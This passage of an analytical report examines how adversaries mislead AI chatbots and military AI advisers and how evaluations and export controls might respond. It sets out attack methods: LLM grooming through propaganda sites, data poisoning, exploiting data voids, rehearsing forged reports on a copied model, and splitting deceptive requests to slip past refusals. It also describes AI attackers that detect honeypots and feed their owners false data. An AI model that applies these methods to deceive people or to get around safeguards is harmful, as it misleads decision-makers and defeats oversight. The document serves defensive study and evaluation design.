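The best-documented attempts to mislead large language models (LLMs) target chatbots used by the public. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

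Planted articles can reach a chatbot through its training data or through the web searches it runs to answer questions. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* stresses that the search route works immediately and leaves the model itself unchanged. Companies already sell a similar service to advertisers who want chatbots to mention their brands.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, using three styles of question. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 per cent of 450 answers, according to the UNITED24 Media reporter Daly. This figure became well known, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a later audit published by Harvard, criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using some meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and sometimes counting answers as repeating a story when they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

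In April 2025, the Harvard audit put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of these used the site to support the falsehood. All 34 answered narrow questions, such as those about detailed claims on biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The audit attributes this to "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little, and finds little sign that Russia had successfully groomed the models.

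This audit was small and covered a single day, but its explanation seems better than NewsGuard's for ordinary users, who rarely ask such narrow questions. It is less reassuring for military staff, because an officer might ask whether a particular bridge is intact or which unit is in a particular village, and hardly anyone will have written about it. Data voids are therefore normal near a front line. Lawfare argues that false stories can exploit these voids after spreading through enough fringe outlets, and the Harvard audit accepts that someone may create a void deliberately.

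Later audits found higher rates, partly because they counted different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined what four chatbots said about the war in Ukraine. Nearly one in five answers referred to outlets controlled by the Russian state, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. The American think tank FDD (2026) found state-aligned sources in 57 per cent of answers about three conflicts, but it told the chatbots to cite their sources and counted the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera as state-aligned. Citing a state-aligned source also does not necessarily mean repeating a false claim.

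Two audits measured more directly how often chatbots repeat false claims. In January 2026 eleven chatbots repeated ten false claims in the news more than 28 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The British think tank Demos tested five models with claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. One claim was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. The models treated the claims as credible or as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6 per cent of answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52 per cent (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026).

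In the remaining 30.9 per cent, the models discussed the subject without revealing that the organisation was under sanctions. This may be the most worrying result for a military staff, because an officer who reads a sensible summary has no reason to look up its source. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested an old model, since retired, that was available only to developers, which is a fair reason not to apply the exact figures to today's chatbots.

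Israel is involved as well as Russia, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Chatbots can also favour their home country's government without any planted articles. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

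*How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned that Russia was flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles so that they would repeat Kremlin narratives as fact. The evidence supports him on the scale of the campaign but less well on its effect, since chatbots usually reject the claims and the number of articles measures only Russia's effort.

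None of these audits involved a military staff, and a campaign that spreads general hostility to Ukraine is not aimed at a specific decision. But planted stories could still reach a headquarters, because MetaConstellation takes in social media posts and any officer with a phone can ask a chatbot about a town. A week before an attack, a deceiver could plant a few stories about one bridge, which would come much closer to passing the five-part test than the 3.6 million articles do.

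### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding misleading material to a model's training data. In Leonenko's terms, it changes the filter itself, because training supplies the concepts and experience the model uses to interpret a report. Poisoning can also affect software that never searches the web, such as a language model on a classified network, if the developer trained the model on public data.

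Poisoning also suits military operations badly. The attacker has to place the material before the developer collects it, and the material has to survive filtering. Months may then pass before anyone uses the model, and the attacker might never find out whether the poisoning worked. An attacker who needs a reserve brigade to move on a particular night would get more from a planted report.

Developers can remove suspect material before training. The team behind the language model TildeOpen excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and believed it was the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way. Filtering from a list misses any site that nobody has identified yet.

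An adversary could also mislead software that recognises vehicles, because the adversary decides what its vehicles look like and where people can photograph them. If an army trains the software on pictures from the enemy's exercises, the enemy could fit its tanks with distinctive equipment for every exercise and remove it before a war. Ionov's suggestion of publishing a distorted doctrine works the same way, since the target learns a false lesson long before using it.

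### Decoys for AI attackers

Defenders can deceive an enemy's AI too. A honeypot is a decoy computer system built to attract attackers, waste their time and record what they do. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested whether AI systems that carry out attacks on their own can recognise honeypots. It compared two versions of the same attacker, identical except that one's instructions included information about how to recognise known decoys.

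The uninformed attacker identified 19 per cent of the honeypots, and the informed one 97 per cent. The informed attacker mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7 per cent of the time, so it hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. Cordeiro and colleagues also showed that an attacker who recognises a decoy can make it report false information to its owner. This is an example of the risk Ionov warned commanders about, that an enemy who discovers a deception may begin one of its own.

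These results suggest that an AI system is much harder to deceive when it has been told what to look for. A similar warning might improve the advice of the models in WARBENCH, though this needs testing. The comparison also favors the informed attacker, because researchers already knew the telltale signs of the decoys used. An attacker facing a new kind of dummy tank may not know its faults.

### Officers who trust the machine too much or too little

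Misleading an AI adviser achieves nothing if the officer ignores its advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation uncritically. Wilcox and Metcalf saw it in the War College game, where the organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan. Once allowed to use it, the team immediately asked for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and about thirty minutes into play the team realised that it would not work. Even then, one player answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

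Nobody was deceiving Donovan when this mistake occurred. A controller who caused such a mistake on purpose would gain thirty minutes, and perhaps more, because the first plan had shaped how the team thought about the problem. This effect, called anchoring, could persist after the team discovered that the plan was wrong.

In another exercise that month, army strategists in training had to draft a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. But Taiwan never entered their analysis or the machine's, because nobody had mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf, who acknowledge that both cases are anecdotal, conclude that such systems can't suggest what lies outside their data. One exercise with an older model doesn't support so broad a conclusion, since a better prompt or a newer model might well have raised Taiwan.

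In a controlled experiment by Marusich and colleagues, neutral explanations led people to follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. This is consistent with the result of the first game, although the experiment's participants had less reason than an officer to check the advice.

Distrust can also help a deceiver, because officers may ignore an AI adviser's correct warnings after several false alarms. A controller might therefore feed the adviser obvious falsehoods for a few weeks, expecting the staff to notice the errors and switch it off. Or the controller might let the adviser be right for weeks, so that officers stop checking it, before planting an important false report.

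### The copied adviser

An adversary who wants to predict a general has only an incomplete record to work from, but may be able to obtain the same AI model that advises the general. If a headquarters uses an open-weight model, its enemy can download an identical copy and question it in private for as long as it likes.

Adversaries can also easily get access to commercial models. The War College team's adviser ran on GPT-4o, which the public was using through ChatGPT at the time. Companies can ban hostile users, but some get through. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Russians had used its Claude models for espionage, propaganda campaigns and drone development, according to *Пропаганда, шпигунство і розробка дронів. Як Росія використовує ШІ Claude у війні*, on the Ukrainian site Texty.

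An opponent with a copy of the AI adviser could privately test it for predictable behavior. WARBENCH, for example, found that models fall back on troop numbers when other details are missing, and that the commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none set in the former Soviet Union. The opponent could also rehearse a deception on the copy without the target learning of the failed attempts.

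Suppose, using invented figures, that a false report fools an officer working alone 40 per cent of the time. The officer then gets an AI adviser, which the report fools half the time. The officer follows the adviser 60 per cent of the time when it is fooled, and still believes the report 10 per cent of the time when the adviser identifies it as false. The deception now works 35 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), so the adviser has helped slightly.

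An opponent with a copy of the adviser can test ten versions of the report on it first. If each version has an independent 50 per cent chance of fooling the copy, at least one will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999). If that version then fools the real adviser 90 per cent of the time, the deception works in 55 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the officer would be better off without the adviser. On these figures, the adviser protects the officer only if the report fools it less than 60 per cent of the time.

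Whether 90 per cent is realistic depends on how closely the copy matches the original. In the Harvard audit, instances of the same chatbot given the same question disagreed on whether to support a false claim in only 3 to 4 per cent of comparisons for three of the four chatbots, and in 17 per cent for Gemini. By contrast, the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers about escalation when the order of the options changed. Consistent answers make an adviser easier to use, but they also help an adversary rehearse against it.

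The AI system in a headquarters has staff instructions, classified reports and possibly extra training that an opponent's copy of the model lacks. A forged message that misleads the copy might still fail in the headquarters if a drone feed contradicts it. The opponent also has to know which model the headquarters uses, and an update could make months of testing on the copy useless.

### Defences and their limits

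Independent sources are the most important defence because, as in the invented battle, two reports from one deception staff are no better evidence than one. An adviser can allow for this only if someone records where each report came from, and the Demos results suggest that models don't reliably pass such information on. Checking a report's origin also can't expose a physical decoy, because a brigade's own drone can photograph a dummy tank and the picture's origin will be recorded correctly.

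Blocking known propaganda sites is only a partial defense. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

A headquarters could consult several models and act only when most agree. If a false report has a 20 per cent chance of fooling each of three models, and their errors are independent, it will fool a majority about 10 per cent of the time. But their errors probably aren't independent, because the models learn from much of the same text and would read the same report. In the Harvard audit, several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions, and all five models in the Demos test cited the fake human rights group favourably. If the models always fail together, the chance of fooling a majority stays at 20 per cent, and their agreement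 may make the staff more confident in the error.

Human review is the last safeguard, and it works only if the reviewer looks at the evidence. An officer who approves the AI's summary because it is clear has checked only the writing. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting the AI, which should reduce anchoring, and that training show officers how the models fail. Both take time, and Ionov advised shortening the enemy's decision to take that time away.

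A staff could also keep one good source, such as a brigade's own drone feed, away from the AI adviser and use it only to check the advice. An opponent rehearsing with a copy of the adviser couldn't tailor the adviser's answers to a source that the adviser never sees, though it could still try to fool the drone. The advice may get only slightly worse without that source. In WARBENCH, deleting 20 per cent of the information lowered the best model's score from 0.84 to 0.82. However, Li and colleagues deleted sentences at random, while a staff would be holding back one of its best sources.

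## What should evaluations measure?

Testing whether a precaution such as withholding the drone feed works would require trying to deceive a military staff and counting its wrong decisions. No AI developer or regulator appears to have published such a test. The developers and regulators that study persuasion mostly measure whether a model can change the opinions of paid volunteers or of another model, and they disagree about whether persuasion is dangerous enough to need testing before release.

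### What developers and regulators promise

OpenAI tests models for severe risks before releasing them, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The first version tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracks persuasion.

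OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, an ability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without saying which of them it fails. It also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws and standards for showing where content comes from. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

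This reasoning suits mass political persuasion, whose effects are slow and hard to trace. It suits the deception of a commander less well, because sending a reserve to the wrong place can get many people killed within days, and nobody can undo that. OpenAI could still reply that the danger isn't new, since armies deceived one another long before 2021. But a test would have to establish whether AI makes such deception much more effective.

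OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", abilities that do not yet meet the criteria but need better measurement, and persuasion is not on that list either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the omission in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that persuasion was one of the best things about the first version and was missing from other laboratories' frameworks. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

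The subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote the framework to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice. Its examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The risks it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This threshold is much lower than thousands of deaths, and losses from a misdirected brigade could easily meet it.

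OpenAI sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. Monitoring shows what real users do, and it exposed the Russian and Iranian false fronts of October 2026. But a company can monitor only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes operators who combine AI with ordinary websites and sometimes use several companies' models. An attack on one headquarters might also need only a few messages, which would be hard to notice among millions.

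OpenAI's rules may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September announcement that its Astra model had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold, still linked to the company's 2025 announcement of the framework.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Providers of the most capable models who sign it commit to assessing harmful manipulation (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the Code and the Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. For example, the Act bans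 subliminal techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues work, has added manipulation to the abilities it evaluates before release under its Frontier Safety Framework. Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring attempts at manipulation as well as outcomes because a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails, and frequent attempts might predict success. Their own study tested whether frequent attempts do predict success.

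Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024. However, the safety commitment that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) quote in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* concerns whether a model would significantly help someone deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed, so an ability missing from a company's list may get little attention until someone misuses it.

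### Attempts and outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had hidden instructions to persuade them. For half of this group, the instructions also included using manipulative techniques such as inducing guilt, fear or false urgency. For the rest, the instructions prohibited deceiving participants or inventing facts.

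Afterwards the researchers measured changes in belief and asked participants to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. They used another language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. It detected at least one in 30.3 per cent of the replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of the other replies.

Despite this difference, the two versions mostly had similar effects. On policy, both outperformed the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version was better only at strengthening beliefs people already held. On health, it was better at reversing people's preferences, but the version without the manipulative instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change and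 disparaging other people with more, but these correlations do not show what caused the change.

The most useful false report might contain no emotional appeal, so an evaluation that counts manipulative replies would be a poor guide to whether a model can deceive an officer. Marusich and colleagues' results for neutral explanations support this.

The results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States, while British and American participants usually responded similarly. Testing American volunteers, or one army's officers, might therefore reveal little about how officers in other countries would respond, even allied ones.

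The experiment also differed from war in that participants couldn't check what they were told. Some of the organisations they could support were fictitious, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window to prevent checking. This was sensible for the experiment, but checking is a headquarters' main defence. Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the model only as the manipulator, not as a tool for producing deceptive content, which is probably how a deception staff would mostly use it.

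### Scores that depend on the test

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), describes two tests of how well ten models could persuade another model. In one, the models tried to reverse the other model's attitude, and in the second, they tried to sway its vote. Success rates were high, but the two tests ranked the models differently.

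| Model | Reversing an attitude | Swaying a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.2% | 94.4% |

Doubao had the lowest success rate of the ten models on the first test and the highest on the second. The first test counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, so a rate of 98.8 per cent does not mean that almost every conversation reversed an opinion. The results also do not show how people would respond, because the target was always a language model.

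In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues published a more systematic comparison of nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. For the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the five most capable models, which matter most to regulators, the average was zero.

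Refusals explained part of the disagreement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument, but in the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a game that required it to trick another model into saying a secret word. In a test that asked for a persuasive paragraph supporting a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead 64 per cent of the time. When it supported the claim, it succeeded in 91 per cent of cases, compared with a median of 63 per cent across the models.

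A low score can therefore mean that a model refuses to manipulate people, even if it is able to. This is reassuring if the user is an ordinary customer and the refusals hold, but much less so if the user is a state that can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or split a deception into requests that look innocent. OpenAI tests the abilities it tracks on versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, but it no longer tracks persuasion.

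Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk, stating what the tester asked the model to do, and reporting refusals separately from success. Most of their tests used a single simulated listener, GPT-4.1 mini, so the study shows that the tests give conflicting results but not which of them best predicts an effect on people. A better evaluation would start from the decision that an adversary wants the target to make.

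### A trial with officers

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety tests should measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. They recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. A trial of reflexive control would give the AI to the deceivers and measure their success by what their opponents decide.

In one trial, serving officers could each command the defence in a simulated crisis like the invented battle, with one reserve brigade and a deadline for placing it. Some would face a human deception team. Others would face an equally skilled team with the same time and ordinary software, but also with access to the best available AI models. A third group could face AI working alone. The trial should also include diplomats or intelligence analysts, with decisions suited to their work, because they may be more or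 less resistant to deception than officers are.

The five-part test supplies most of the rules. The officers must have the authority to make the decision within the exercise. Before it starts, the deception team writes down the decision it wants them to make and gives this to the organisers, so that the team can't claim some other mistake as its success. The team can send information only by routes open to a real enemy, such as staged truck movements, intercepted radio traffic, social media posts and telephone calls. It gets only the feedback that an enemy's drones or spies could provide. The organisers count a success only if the reserve is still in the wrong place when the attack begins and can't return in time.

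The officers would know that an enemy might deceive them, and they could check what they heard by calling a neighbouring brigade or sending up a drone, for example. Each check would use some of the time before the deadline. This would test the kind of deception that Akbulut and colleagues' experiment excluded, in which the target can look for evidence that the deceiver does not control.

Evaluations should measure more than wrong decisions under deception, because an officer could resist every false report by believing nothing. In some exercises the reports should be true, and the organisers should count a failure to act on them as a mistake. This would show whether AI had only made officers distrust everything. Another group should face no deception, to show how often officers make the same wrong decisions anyway.

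### How many officers it would take

Suppose the human deception team gets 30 per cent of officers to make the wrong decision, and AI raises the figure to 45 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size (80 per cent statistical power), with the usual 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference where there is none, researchers would need about 163 officers in each group. Detecting a smaller rise would require far more.

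| Rise in wrong decisions | Officers per group, 80% power | Officers per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 45% | 163 | 268 |
| From 30% to 35% | 1,377 | 2,278 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 per cent power because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern, but a rate that starts at 30 per cent can rise at most about 3.3-fold, to 100 per cent. For deception, it would make more sense to set the threshold as a difference in percentage points, based on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

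Even the smallest comparison, with two groups, would need 326 officers, more than the 214 national security experts in the Taiwan wargame. Adding a group facing AI alone and another facing no deception would raise the total to 652. Persuasion researchers can recruit tens of thousands of members of the public, but few armies could spare the 2,754 officers needed to detect the smaller rise.

These calculations also assume that officers' results are independent, which they may not be. If a single deception team faced every officer in a group, the trial would partly measure that team's talent. Suppose instead that each team faces ten officers, whose results have a slight correlation of 0.05. Each group then needs 1.45 times as many officers (1 + 9 × 0.05), or 237 instead of 163, and 24 deception teams. If officers decide together in staffs of five, each group needs 163 staffs, or 815 officers,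 even before this adjustment.

The organisers could use fewer officers by giving each one several decisions. With five decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.3 between them, about 72 officers per group would provide as much information as 163 making one decision each. But officers who have just discovered a deception will be more suspicious the next time. The organisers would have to vary the order of the exercises and mix in true reports, and the later decisions might still differ from the first.

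A small trial can easily miss a real effect. With 163 officers per group, researchers would have about a 16 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. A developer could run such a trial, find no significant difference and announce that its model was safe. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers instead state in advance how large an effect they would regard as harmless, then show that the result falls within that limit.

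Models may also change faster than researchers can recruit officers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to learn how scores on automated tests relate to uplift, then running new human trials only when the forecast is worrying. This is sensible in principle, but the nine persuasion tests disagree with one another, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to predict officers' mistakes. Researchers would have to run several expensive human trials before they could trust an automated substitute.

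### A parallel test of AI advisers

The same scenarios could test the AI systems that advise officers. A deception team would choose false reports to make the adviser recommend a particular decision, whereas WARBENCH replaced details at random. One team would rehearse on a copy of the adviser, and another would have no copy. Comparing their results would show whether giving deceivers a copy is as dangerous as the earlier calculation suggested.

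Software can answer thousands of questions overnight, so this part of the evaluation doesn't need officers. But 1,377 runs of one scenario would only show how the adviser behaves in that scenario. Researchers would need several hundred different scenarios, written by people who understand military planning. They should also report how often the adviser dismisses true warnings.

Evaluations should measure whether a model accepts good evidence as well as whether it resists manipulation. As a defence against persuasion, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on records of how people resist it, which reduced the average shift in the smaller model's opinion by 62 per cent without harming its general abilities. But the training rewarded the model for keeping its position on subjects where its opinion was strong. An adviser trained this way might resist a true report as firmly as a false one,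 whereas an officer needs an adviser that changes its position when the evidence is good.

A final stage would include the officers again, because bad advice causes harm only if someone follows it. Half of the officers would work with the adviser and half without. Within each half, some officers would face deception teams that use AI and others would face teams that don't. This design could show whether the adviser reduces or increases the attacker's advantage from AI. To detect a 15-point change in that advantage, the organisers would need about 1,300 officers in total, with roughly twice as many in each of the four groups as in the simple comparison.

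### Objections to such tests

Officers in an exercise know that nobody will die. They may check less carefully than they would in war, or suspect a trick more readily because they know somebody is running an experiment. The difference between the two groups might still be informative if these distortions affect both equally, but it is unreliable if they affect one group more than the other. For example, AI might be most useful for wearing down a staff with plausible messages over three exhausting weeks, and a rested volunteer playing for an afternoon would never reach that point.

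Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating safe substitute tasks by checking whether performance on them predicts performance on similar tasks. They propose that a substitute should explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in results on the similar task, which is a modest standard. Organisers could check whether results from the simulated crisis predict results in large field exercises, where officers are tired and the decoys are real. Nobody can check the results against a future war, but the simulation would still resemble a headquarters much more closely than the conversations between two chatbots that most automated tests now use.

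The trial could also help attackers, because its records would show which forged messages fooled which officers. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that uplift studies can expose dangerous methods, and they propose that government AI safety institutes keep the research plans in restricted archives and arrange independent reviews before the work begins. The trial's organisers could use invented countries, keep the messages secret, and publish the rates of wrong decisions and the checks that prevented them.

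Some risk would remain, because a hostile state could use even a published rate to judge whether AI deception was worth the investment. However, a state with its own staff colleges can run the same trial in secret, and other countries won't know the answer if they refuse to run it. This argument is weaker for small groups without officers to test on, which is a good reason to keep the methods restricted.

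The hardest objection to answer is that even if a trial found a large uplift, developers might have no useful safeguard to add. When a model can help to make a biological weapon, its developer can train it to refuse such requests. But a deceiver might ask for a plausible supply report, a villager's worried letter or a summary of an enemy general's speeches, and a novelist, a journalist or an officer preparing an exercise might ask for the same things. Blocking these requests would stop a lot of lawful writing, and a careful deceiver could still split the work into smaller pieces. This difficulty is partly why OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable.

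Some requests, such as one to imitate a living official's voice, are easier to recognise, and the trial could show whether blocking those few would make much difference. More of the benefit would go to the people under attack. If most of the deceived officers had skipped a call-back that would have exposed the forgery, an army could make the call-back compulsory without any change to the model. If officers were deceived even after checking, the army would need better sensors or more time. If AI added nothing, defence ministries could spend the money on other problems. A defence ministry would be a better organiser than an AI company because it has the officers and can change the procedures that fail.

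## Could export controls reach these capabilities?

A defence ministry may want to keep useful AI away from the enemy's deception staff as well as make its own officers harder to deceive. The usual legal tool is export control, which restricts sending goods, software, technology or services to certain countries, users or uses. American controls can also cover information and money, as Cremean (2026) notes. Whether export controls could deny an enemy the ability to predict, to fabricate, to persuade and to mislead machines depends on what a law can describe and what officials can detect crossing a border.

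### American law in December 2026

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips and sales of many other products to certain customers. It has no general control on AI models, although the government has tried to impose one in two ways.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made the first attempt in January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights (the trained parameters) of certain models to any country. The rule applied to models whose developers keep the weights private and whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It excluded models with public weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, so a developer could have published its weights for everyone, including Russia,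 without a licence. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 and deleted the legal category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The other attempt lasted 18 days. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in writing that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The concern was hacking, because researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce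 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department exempted some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the restrictions four days later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the authority to do this. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Nobody can be sure how a court would rule on a similar letter about a model's skill at persuasion.

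The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. Exporters may ship to China no more than half the quantity they ship to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

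A stricter rule on remote use took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips had been renting them in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China and Russia. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that this computing power could support. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or products a person sees, because it considers them less dangerous.

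Despite the reference to disinformation, the rule would hardly hinder an influence campaign. It applies above 12,000,000 points on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. In the example of the close election, an adversary needed 1.25 million conversations. If the chatbot writes 614 words in each, the median in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it must write about 768 million words. If a server with eight H200 chips writes 3,000 words a second across many conversations, it would finish in about three days. The adversary could rent 94 such servers without reaching the threshold.

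### Rules about customers

Some American export rules depend on who receives an item. Section 744.21 of the export regulations requires a licence for many products going to the Chinese military, and for anything within the regulations' scope going to the Russian military. Section 744.22 requires a licence for items going to military intelligence services, such as Russia's GRU, even if the item is an ordinary office computer. These rules work better against deception than a list of dangerous products would, because a deception staff mostly uses the same tools as everyone else.

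They have a large gap, however. The regulations don't cover published software, which includes any software that anyone may download without restriction. The GRU therefore breaks no American export rule by downloading an open-weight model. An American who knowingly helps the GRU use it could break the rules, because section 744.6 also restricts services that Americans provide to foreign military intelligence.

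A civilian contractor is harder to fit into these categories than an army, and it can set up a new company when a government lists the old one. In September 2025 BIS extended its end-user controls to affiliates of listed entities, but that November it suspended the extension for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The 2021 list of controlled items has no entry for language models and exempts software in the public domain from most controls. Article 4 lets governments control unlisted items bound for "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo. The regulation defines military end-use as incorporating an item into weapons or other listed military goods, or using it to develop, produce or maintain them, so the term does not cover a deception staff using a model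 to draft false supply reports.

Article 5 is more relevant because it covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance" items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through their data. Software that secretly collects a general's messages to build a profile of him might qualify, but a chatbot that later plays him in a rehearsal would not, even though forecasting his behavior depends on both.

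### Earlier controls on information tools

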